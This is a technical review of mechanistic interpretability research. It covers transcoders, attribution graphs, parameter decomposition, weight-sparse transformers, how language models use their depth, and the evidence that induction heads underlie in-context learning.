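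*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes between reconstruction (how closely a substitute matches the output of one MLP layer) and replacement (how well the whole model predicts with all the substitutes in place). Good reconstruction sometimes leads to good replacement, but not always, because a small error in a direction that later layers depend on can harm predictions more than a larger error in a direction they don't use.

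Trained models tolerate some severe changes. *SimDiff* (2026) reports a method for choosing which layers to delete. With this method, LLaMA2-7B kept over 91% of its performance after losing a quarter of its layers. This suggests that errors don't always grow out of control. But the tolerance depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a test of general knowledge but a larger effect on mathematics.

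### How much of their depth models use

Depth would be less of an obstacle if later layers mostly repeated or refined the work of earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues tested this by skipping one layer at a time, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematical word problems, and measuring how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model affected the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one, but it had little effect on the layers after it and almost none on the computation at later token positions. The researchers concluded that the second half mainly adjusts the probabilities for the current prediction and does not produce intermediate results for later layers to use.

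They did not find that harder problems used more layers, either. They compared mathematics problems of different difficulty and questions requiring different numbers of reasoning steps, with 20 examples at each level. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model were a stretched-out version of the smaller one.

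Liu and colleagues reached a similar view by studying how loss depends on depth. They fitted a formula to about 200 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth roughly halves each time the number of layers doubles. They think most middle layers make similar estimates with different errors, which partly cancel when the layers add their outputs together. The changes made by neighbouring layers were only weakly related, which fits this account better than it fits a smooth step-by-step process. The evidence is indirect and comes partly from experiments with small artificial networks.

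Other results suggest that models can adapt their use of depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested models from five families, ranging from 120 million to 14 billion parameters, on a relational reasoning task and found some evidence that larger models need fewer layers for easier cases. The effect was clearest in models with less constrained training. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation, unlike the pretrained models.

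Repetition between layers could make reverse engineering easier or harder. It could mean that a model contains far fewer distinct mechanisms than layers, and that errors introduced in the second half do not propagate far. But if 30 layers each do a small part of the same job, no single layer contains the mechanism, and removing one may change very little. As with the neurons that add numbers, the explanation might only become visible when the contributions are summed. Multi-step mechanisms may also span layers that are far apart. Csordás and colleagues found a few strong connections between particular pairs of layers, some of them distant, of the kind that induction heads would produce.

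### Newer designs use depth differently

Much of this evidence comes from models in which every layer adds its output to one stream with equal weight. Some recent models work differently. In a design called Attention Residuals, which *Depth Memory* (2026) describes, the input to layer l is

aₗ = Σᵢ αₗᵢ vᵢ

where v₀ is the embedding and each other vᵢ is the output of an earlier layer. The weights αₗᵢ add up to 1, and a softmax recalculates them for every token. In a standard transformer all of these weights equal 1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another design, with several parallel residual streams. If X is the set of streams and F is a layer, the update is

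X → BX + C F(AX)

A combines the streams into the layer's input, B mixes the streams with one another, and C distributes the layer's output among the streams. All three depend partly on the current text.

In both designs, the text determines how much of one neuron's output reaches a neuron in another layer, so the connection between them is no longer one fixed number. A researcher can freeze these mixing weights, as with attention patterns, and expand the model as before, but the result describes the model's behavior only on the text that produced those weights.

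These designs can also make layers depend more on one another. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten architectures with about 400 million parameters each and repeated the layer-skipping test. In the last three quarters of a 32-layer model, skipping a layer changed a later layer's output by more than 45% for about 1% of layer pairs in the standard design, 7% with parallel streams and 16% with full Attention Residuals. Swapping two of these layers changed the loss by more than 15% for about 8%, 35% and 46% of pairs respectively.

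Large models often use modified versions of these designs, which benefited less from extra layers in *DepthBench*. DeepSeek-V4 restricts how its streams mix to keep training stable. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that groups its layers into blocks of eight and sums the outputs within each block before weighting them. Interpretability researchers have begun to adapt their tools, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) applies ablation and activation patching to models with parallel streams.

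## How far do simplified substitutes for the model get?

When researchers can't read part of a model directly, they can train a simpler network to imitate it and read that instead. They can also split the model's own weights into simpler parts, or train a new model to be readable from the start. In each case, they have to establish how much they can learn from the readable version about the model they wanted to understand.

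### Transcoders

A **sparse autoencoder** is a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reproduce a model's activations while keeping most of its hidden units inactive. The hidden units often correspond to recognisable features. But an autoencoder describes the activations at only one point in the model. If a researcher trains one autoencoder on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, every connection between the two sets of features still runs through thousands of neurons.

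A **transcoder** has the same form, but it learns to produce the MLP layer's output from the layer's input. In the version that Dunefsky and colleagues studied, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

T(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the activity of one feature, and b_enc and b_dec are constants. A feature's encoder vector, which is a row of W_enc, determines which inputs activate the feature. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what the feature adds to the residual stream. Training minimises

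‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the imitation error, and the second penalises activity. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the imitation worse.

Suppose feature A in an early layer's transcoder has the decoder vector d, and feature B in a later layer's has the encoder vector e. The direct contribution of A to B's input is

z_A × (d · e)

The dot product d · e is the virtual weight between the two features. It is the same for every text, while A's activity, z_A, depends on the text. If d · e is 0.5 and z_A is 3, the contribution is 1.5. A researcher can also use virtual weights to see how strongly a feature for English surnames would act on the target of the Polish-surname feature, which activation patching on one text couldn't show.

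As with ordinary neurons, multiplying the embedding table by a feature's encoder vector gives a score for every token. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

A transcoder is an MLP layer, and connections between ordinary ReLU neurons split into a fixed and a variable part in the same way. Transcoders help because their units are easier to describe than ordinary neurons, and few of them are active at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 autoencoder features from the same layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and judged each one without knowing which kind it was. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

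In models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the models' predictions at least as well as autoencoders with similar numbers of active features. This comparison may have favoured transcoders, because the researchers tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

The fixed connections describe the transcoder for all inputs, but they describe the original MLP layer only where the transcoder imitates it well. Transcoders also don't replace attention. If feature A affects feature B through an attention head, A's contribution depends on how much the head attends to A's position, which changes with the text.

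### One substitute for all the MLP layers

When each layer has its own transcoder, researchers may still have to follow long chains of features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a chain of seven features, all representing Copenhagen, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:".

They avoided such chains with a **cross-layer transcoder**. Each of its features takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If z_k contains the activities of the features at layer k, the imitation of the MLP output at layer l is

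ŷ_l = Σₖ W_dec(k→l) z_k

where k runs from the first layer to l. One early Copenhagen feature can now do the work of the whole chain.

The Anthropic team trained cross-layer transcoders of different sizes for two models. The largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and an average imitation error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an average error of about 21.7%. The team also estimated training times for Google's open Gemma 2 models on one H100 processor: about 210 hours for a transcoder with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter model, and 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter model.

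In the 18-layer model, the researchers then replaced all the MLP layers with the largest substitute and left the attention layers in place. They tested the modified model on prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases. The modified model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of these prompts.

### Attribution graphs

A substitute that disagrees with the model half the time can't explain all of the model's answers, so Ameisen and colleagues built a corrected version for each prompt they studied. They ran the original model, recorded the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the substitute's imitation of it, and added that difference to the substitute as a constant. They also froze the attention patterns and the scale factors of the normalisation layers at their values for that prompt. The corrected version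 gives exactly the same output as the model by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two work alike.

An **attribution graph** shows how the parts of this corrected version affect one another. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens and the errors. With everything else frozen, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an arrow in the graph. An error node has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the substitute doesn't represent the error's causes.

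For one prompt, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the prompt's tokens, and the rest started at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share was 37%. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the less influential nodes and arrows and group similar features by hand.

The graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two main routes. One leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour the names of sports in general. The other leads from Jordan's name to features related to basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". But looking up the name is still complicated, as Nanda and colleagues had found. Some of the features in the group for Jordan also respond to other celebrities or to unrelated things, and one responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan".

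For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one route that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. The researchers tested this by reversing the sign of selected features' activity in the original model. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Reversing the features for the 9 should then have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

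Some agreement in these tests is guaranteed. If the graph has an arrow from A to B and the researchers keep the attention patterns frozen, changing A almost has to change B in the predicted direction. The informative test is whether the effects then spread from B to later features as the graph predicts. Across 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

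A broader test compared how the original model and the corrected substitute respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the directions of the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Agreement got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. The researchers also often had to push features well beyond their normal range to change an answer, perhaps because each feature captures only part of a mechanism.

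In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The failures have several causes:

- **Attention.** After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended there because "Aunt" came before it. The older analysis of two-layer models could explain this step. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to the label of the correct option without showing how the model knew that the option was correct.
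- **Unusual text.** When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.
- **Inactive features.** The graph contains only active features, but a model's answer can depend on having switched a feature off. For instance, the model has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress.
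- **Features that are too narrow.** The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, so a mechanism found on one prompt may appear to be absent from another.

Later work extended the graphs to attention, but Bushnaq and colleagues note that it didn't divide attention layers into units that can span several heads.

Cross-layer features also make the model look shallower than it may be. The penalty on activity during training is

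λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖Wᵢ‖ zᵢ)

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the combined size of everything feature i writes and c is a constant. Since tanh never exceeds 1, a feature costs at most λ, however many layers it writes to. Suppose that a step in layer 1 of the model causes a step in layer 2, which causes one in layer 3. Three features, one for each step, can cost up to 3λ. A single feature in layer 1 that writes all three outputs directly costs at most λ. If the steps always occur together, the imitation is equally good, and training favours the single feature. The graph then shows one step where the model takes three.

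Ameisen and colleagues recognise this risk. In their Copenhagen example, separate transcoders for each layer show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other in turn, but the cross-layer graph hides this.

Researchers can therefore use attribution graphs to trace many computations through both MLP layers and depth, but each graph applies to only one prompt. The substitute also has fixed connections that apply to all prompts. When the team examined these directly, interference made most of them hard to understand, except in narrow areas such as adding small numbers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular models with public weights.

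### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to avoid replacing the model's layers with layers of a different design. Their method, **parameter decomposition**, writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uᵢvᵢᵀ is a simple part that responds to one input direction, vᵢ, and writes along one output direction, uᵢ. The remainder Δ, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact. Any matrix has infinitely many such splits, so the method looks for one in which the model needs only a few parts for each token.

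A helper network estimates the importance of each part at each token position, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a part has an importance of 0, removing any fraction of it should leave the prediction unchanged. This must also hold when any combination of unimportant parts is removed. For example, if one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit by 5, so both count as important. During training, the method removes unimportant parts by random amounts and also searches for the combination of removals that most damages the prediction.

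The researchers applied this method, which works on any weight matrix, to the 24 attention and MLP matrices of their four-layer, 67-million-parameter model. They found about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 were important at each token position. The number of parts in use stayed about the same when they gave the method more capacity, while transcoders kept splitting features into narrower ones.

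The model's loss was 2.71, and it rose to 2.72 when the researchers kept all the parts but left out the remainders. When they kept only the parts with an importance above zero at each position, the loss rose to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Much of what the model learned therefore depends on parts that the method treats as unimportant.

A case study shows why the method tests so many combinations. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers ran two searches for the parts that produce this prediction. The first only required the prediction to hold when everything else was removed, and it found 6 parts. These form two routes, one that carries forward the femaleness of "princess" and one that predicts a pronoun after "lost". The second search also tested damaging combinations and found 150 parts.

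| Parts kept | Probability of "her", other parts removed | Other parts removed by random amounts | Most damaging combination removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The small circuit predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does, because it leaves out routes that favour other words. A researcher who ran only the first test might accept the circuit as a complete explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in much of the earlier research that found circuits by removing everything else at once. They did not try to explain all 150 parts.

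The decomposition isn't fully robust either. After the researchers had searched for damaging combinations for 20 steps, the change in predictions, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 320 steps, the KL divergence was 40.2.

Goodfire's technical appendix argues that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Together they typically contribute only about 0.1. But if an adversary removes all the negative ones, the roughly 50 positive ones that remain add up to about 0.5, even though none of these circuits matters much in normal use. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough.

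The size of the helper network is another obstacle to using the method on large models. Based on the dimensions listed in the appendix, the network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it was used to study.

Unlike a transcoder's features, the parts belong to the model's actual weights, and each part is the same for every input, so it is possible to edit them. The researchers changed one part's output direction so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. They had also chosen an easy case, in which a few parts dealt almost exclusively with emoticons.

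Each explanation of how the parts work together is still specific to one prompt. The graph for "her" shows how strongly one part influenced another on that text, but not the general rule that connects them. That rule still depends on the nonlinear functions in the MLP and attention layers, so parameter decomposition gives researchers better parts to study but doesn't fully solve the original problem.

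### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the model instead. After every training update, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

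The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task after they mean-ablated everything else. At the same level of performance, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

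One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The copied output determines the prediction there.

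Another circuit determines whether a list is nested inside another list and so needs two closing brackets. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough. For example, if each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Correctly predicting a mistake on new inputs is stronger evidence than reproducing known answers.

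These circuits still cover only selected tasks. The team chose three of them because they looked simple, and spent about a day analysing each by hand. Some of the neurons kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a single weight has the same meaning across all of a model's usual texts. They removed one MLP weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where its removal mattered. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied and, in a separate test, only where it did not.

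If removing the weight raises the loss, restoring it only where the rule applies should repair most of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere should repair very little. A rule passed if the first restoration repaired at least 75% of the damage, the second repaired at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all token positions. The strictest version of the test required a weight's average score to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

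| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, general text (Pythia, 70 million parameters) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages include only nonzero weights. Sparse training helps, but even in the best model, 85% of these weights failed the strictest test. In the sparse models, the weights with the largest effects did better, and roughly a quarter of them passed. A rule also identifies only when a weight matters, so someone would still have to work out what the weight does in those cases.

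Sparse training reduces superposition, but it makes models less capable for their size and extremely inefficient to train and run. Making the models larger reduces this loss in capability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside small networks called bridges, which convert one model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. The training rewards combinations of layers from both models that predict the same tokens as the ordinary model. The team describes its results as preliminary. The sparse model is another substitute here, and even a good match between the predictions doesn't prove that both models use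 the same mechanism.

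## How was a case about large models built without reading their weights?

Olsson and colleagues had none of these substitutes in 2022, when they tried to explain how models with up to 13 billion parameters get better at prediction as they read more of a text. They did understand one mechanism well in small attention-only models, the induction head. They hypothesized that induction heads carry out most in-context learning in transformers of every size.

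For the hypothesis to be true, induction heads must do more than repeat exact tokens. A basic induction head completes "A B … A" with B. The hypothesis also covers heads that do this when the earlier text contains A* and B*, which only resemble A and B. If A* and B* are French words and A and B are their English equivalents, such a head can help translate a sentence.

The researchers studied 34 transformers and performed more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and the researchers saved 200 checkpoints of each of the main small models. The six large models all had MLP layers and ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, but the researchers had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each. They used the remaining models to test the effects of different training data and a changed architecture.

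### What the researchers measured

People use the term "in-context learning" in two ways. The narrower one refers to specific tasks. A user puts a few translated sentences into a prompt, for example, and the model translates the next one, which researchers call few-shot learning. The broader one refers to any improvement in prediction as the model gets more context. Olsson and colleagues chose the broader meaning, although it doesn't isolate any particular ability. Their in-context learning score is

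score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

averaged over many texts. The score is negative if the model predicts the 500th token better than the 50th, and a larger drop means more in-context learning. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and its unit is the nat. A drop of 0.4 nats multiplies this probability by e^0.4 ≈ 1.5, for instance from 20% to 30%.

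The researchers also needed a way to find induction heads in models whose weights they couldn't analyse, so they defined these heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head has to do two things:

- **Prefix matching:** it attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token.
- **Copying:** it raises the logits of the tokens it attends to.

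To measure prefix matching, they generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and calculated how much of each head's attention went to the right earlier positions. A separate copying score, from −1 to 1, depends on how much of the head's positive effect on the logits goes to the token it attends to. As in the earlier tests on two-layer models, the random tokens rule out heads that only attend to words that would plausibly come next. Scores varied continuously, but a clear group of heads scored far above chance.

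In small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with measures calculated from the weights, such as the eigenvalue test for copying. But a score only shows what a head does on repeated text, so two heads with the same score can belong to different circuits. The researchers saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and writes their positions into the current token's residual stream. The induction head then attends one position further along. This uses Q-composition, whereas the induction heads in the small models relied mainly on K-composition.

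### A sudden change early in training

In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. These models predicted the 500th token of a context better than the 50th by less than 0.15 nats before this window, and by about 0.4 nats from then on. The researchers put the change at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens when describing the small models. Induction heads formed in the same window as the improvement. The one-layer models never formed induction heads or developed much in-context learning.

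The change showed up in the overall loss, which briefly fell faster and left a small bump in the curve. Because the loss is averaged over many tokens, learning a skill like arithmetic would barely affect it. A visible bump therefore suggests a broad change in the model's predictions. The researchers called the event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

They also tracked how each model's predictions changed during training by recording every checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, taken from different texts. They used principal component analysis to reduce each checkpoint's 10,000 losses to two numbers, which let them draw each model's training as a path on a two-dimensional plot. Every path except the one-layer model's turned sharply during the phase change.

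Changes in how well the models predicted individual tokens hinted more directly at the cause. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at predicting the last part of "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The second result is more informative, because copying from earlier text would explain why a token became harder to predict, and a general improvement wouldn't. Still, this is one paragraph, and the researchers present it as an anecdote.

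They considered whether something in the training procedure had caused the change. Models trained only on books showed the same pattern, and a scheduled change in one setting, weight decay, came too late to explain the change in the small models. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, rose for the first 1.5 billion tokens. This overlaps with the start of the window they gave for the small models, but they didn't think it explained the phase change.

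Two abrupt changes are very unlikely to coincide in so many models unless they are connected. More than 75% of the final in-context learning formed in this window, but induction heads may not be responsible for that whole share, because both changes could have a common cause. The phase change might be when a model learns to combine layers through the residual stream, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms that need several heads. Some later evidence suggests that other heads do change at this time. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, heads that follow syntactic relations can specialise in the same window as induction heads.

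In a simple enough model, researchers can separate these possibilities. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* uses 19 quantities to describe the training of a minimal transformer. The loss fell as the three quantities that form an induction head grew, and this still happened when the researchers removed the others. No one has a comparable list for a large model with MLP layers.

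### What the score leaves out

After the phase change, a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters both scored about 0.4 nats. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so equal scores do not mean that the two models are equally good at using context. With invented numbers, a small model's loss might fall from 4.0 at token 50 to 3.6 at token 500, and a large model's from 2.8 to 2.4, giving both a score of 0.4. The researchers tried other pairs of positions and found only slight differences between models.

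So even if the hypothesis is correct, induction heads could account for most of the score without explaining what large models do better than small ones, including much of their ability to learn a task from a few examples.

The mechanism behind the score could also change during training while the score stays the same. As a model gets better at predicting token 50, the easy improvements are gone, so a further drop of 0.4 nats in loss by token 500 may require additional mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered their argument stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

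Later work gives some reason for this caution. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active parameters each and compared the first heads to pass a test for induction with those that passed it at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads in either group were in both. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that another type of head associated with few-shot learning appeared much later than induction heads in Pythia models.

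### Changing when induction heads can form

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. Normally, an earlier head has to supply each key with information about the previous token. The researchers built this step into the attention layer by mixing each key with the one before it:

kⱼ → σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key at position j, and σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The first token's key stays the same. The researchers called the modified key a "smeared key".

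The text "Mira Voss met Mira" again serves as the example, with a score of 5 for a full match between query and key. If σ(α) is 0.1, the key at "Voss" is 10% the key for "Voss" and 90% the key for "Mira". The query at the final "Mira" therefore scores 4.5 against "Voss", 0.5 against each "Mira", and 0 against the other positions. After the softmax, about 94% of the attention goes to "Voss", so one layer with these mixed keys is enough for an induction head.

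If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier than usual. If they are only one of several sources, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and the two-layer model developed it earlier than an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys. The researchers present results for smeared keys only in one- and two-layer models.

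The smeared-key experiment is better evidence of a causal connection than timing alone, because it changes whether and when the structure can form, and the ability changes with it. Ablation can't test this. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that point in training.

But smeared keys could also help in other ways. Every head in the modified model can use pairs of neighbouring tokens to decide where to attend, which might be useful for recognising names or phrases of several tokens. The experiment doesn't separate these benefits from those of induction. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) describes a later attention design that makes induction heads easier to learn. Large models with this design did better in many settings, but that doesn't show that induction heads were the only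 reason either.

Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning. A large model might have this mechanism and several others, or replace it later in training.

### Removing heads from small models

Ablation gave the strongest evidence. As Elhage and colleagues had done when testing virtual attention heads, the researchers saved a model's attention patterns and imposed them on a second run with one head's output set to zero. Later heads therefore attended to the same positions as before, even if the missing head had helped to choose them. A previous-token head contributes to induction mainly by determining where the induction head attends. The method preserves that contribution when the previous-token head is removed, so it attributes the effect to the induction head.

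In the small attention-only models, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The researchers also compared how removing a head changed the model's losses on the 10,000 tokens with how those losses had changed over the phase change. Removing an induction head tended to push the losses back towards their values before the phase change.

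Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score, which is the drop in loss between tokens 50 and 500. This is probably because a model can predict some tokens either from general patterns in language or from the earlier text. If removing a head makes the model worse at using general patterns, the earlier text makes more of a difference, so the score can rise even though the model as a whole gets worse.

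These results are easy to interpret in attention-only models. With the attention patterns fixed, the logits are almost a sum of separate contributions. The current token's own contribution doesn't depend on the earlier text, so all in-context learning has to come from the attention heads.

MLP layers make head ablations harder to interpret. Removing a head changes the input to later neurons and might disrupt them even if the head has no real role in in-context learning. Conversely, a mechanism might use two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing just one would have little effect even though removing both would do serious damage. The researchers therefore considered the ablations only suggestive evidence about the main mechanism in small models with MLP layers.

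A few results didn't fit the overall pattern, and the researchers couldn't explain them. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score. In the four-layer model with MLP layers, the effects of ablation were much less concentrated in a few heads than in the other models. The six-layer attention-only model had a head that was not an induction head but whose removal looked like a reversal of the phase change.

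Two outside researchers commented on the study before publication. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported finding induction heads in other two-layer attention-only models. His team replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the damage from ablation this avoided. For the previous-token head, it avoided 99%. For the induction head, a simple rule for matching one token avoided about 65%, and allowing two-token matches avoided another 10%. Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, used the behavioural definition to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, another family of public models.

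No one had done the ablations on the large models. The compute needed for ablations grows with the number of parameters to the power of about 1.33, because a larger model has more heads and takes longer to run. Testing a model with 1,000 times as many parameters therefore takes about 10,000 times as much compute.

### Heads that translate and recognise patterns

Even if induction heads form in a large model, they could be limited to repeating names and phrases. Olsson and colleagues looked for heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that met the strict definition on random tokens but also did something more abstract. They describe three heads in detail:

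| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats text exactly | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Helps to translate | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Recognises a pattern | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head worked on a sentence that appeared in English, then French, then German. As the model processed a later version, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next, even when the languages ordered their words differently. It did not always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, and the researchers guessed that later layers process its output further.

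The test for the pattern-matching head used lines of two words and a number. The first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and each of the four combinations has its own number. After "January bird", the head mainly attended to "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but has a different number. Across a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to the correct positions. A head that divided its attention evenly among the earlier numbers would put about 25% there.

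The known mechanism could explain how one head does all this. An induction head compares vectors, and a vector in the residual stream can represent a meaning or a category as well as a particular token. If earlier layers give the English and French words for "temple" similar vectors, the head can match them the same way it matches exact repetitions. The researchers couldn't check this explanation in the weights, because these heads belong to a model with MLP layers.

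"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also uses the way induction heads work to argue that they must contribute something to in-context learning in every model that has them. A longer text contains more earlier cases for the heads to copy from, so the predictions should get better. The argument is stronger for the two-layer attention-only model, which had no other good candidate for the source of in-context learning. Simple copying heads were a poor candidate because they also occur in one-layer models, which never develop much in-context learning.

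These examples make it plausible that induction heads do a wide range of work in large models, but don't show how much of the work they do. The 13-billion-parameter model has 1,600 heads, and the researchers picked three for their interesting behaviour. In models with more than 16 layers, they also saw a few heads that match prefixes but lower the logit of the token they attend to. They didn't know what these heads were for.

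### The step from small models to large ones

The final argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. All the models with more than one layer went through a phase change, formed induction heads, reached a similar in-context learning score and followed similar paths on the map of predictions. Olsson and colleagues asked where between the small and large models the mechanism would change, and why none of their measurements showed a change.

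The position of the induction heads did change with model size. In the small attention-only models they were in the last layer, whereas in the two largest models most were in the first half, leaving many layers that can process their output further. This is compatible with the hypothesis, since translation might need such processing, but it means that the heads' surroundings are quite different in small and large models.

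The researchers graded the evidence for two claims. The first is that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning. They considered the evidence for this strong and causal in both kinds of small model, and of medium strength in large models, where it is correlational and mechanistic. The second claim is that induction heads do most of the work. Here they graded the evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLP layers, and medium but only correlational for large models. Their grades for this second claim differ greatly between the six arguments:

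| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear in the same window | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys shift both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No grade |
| Some heads do abstract tasks | No grade | No grade | Plausibility |
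| The mechanism could do the work | Weak, mechanistic | No grade | No grade |
| Large models resemble small ones | No grade | No grade | Analogy |

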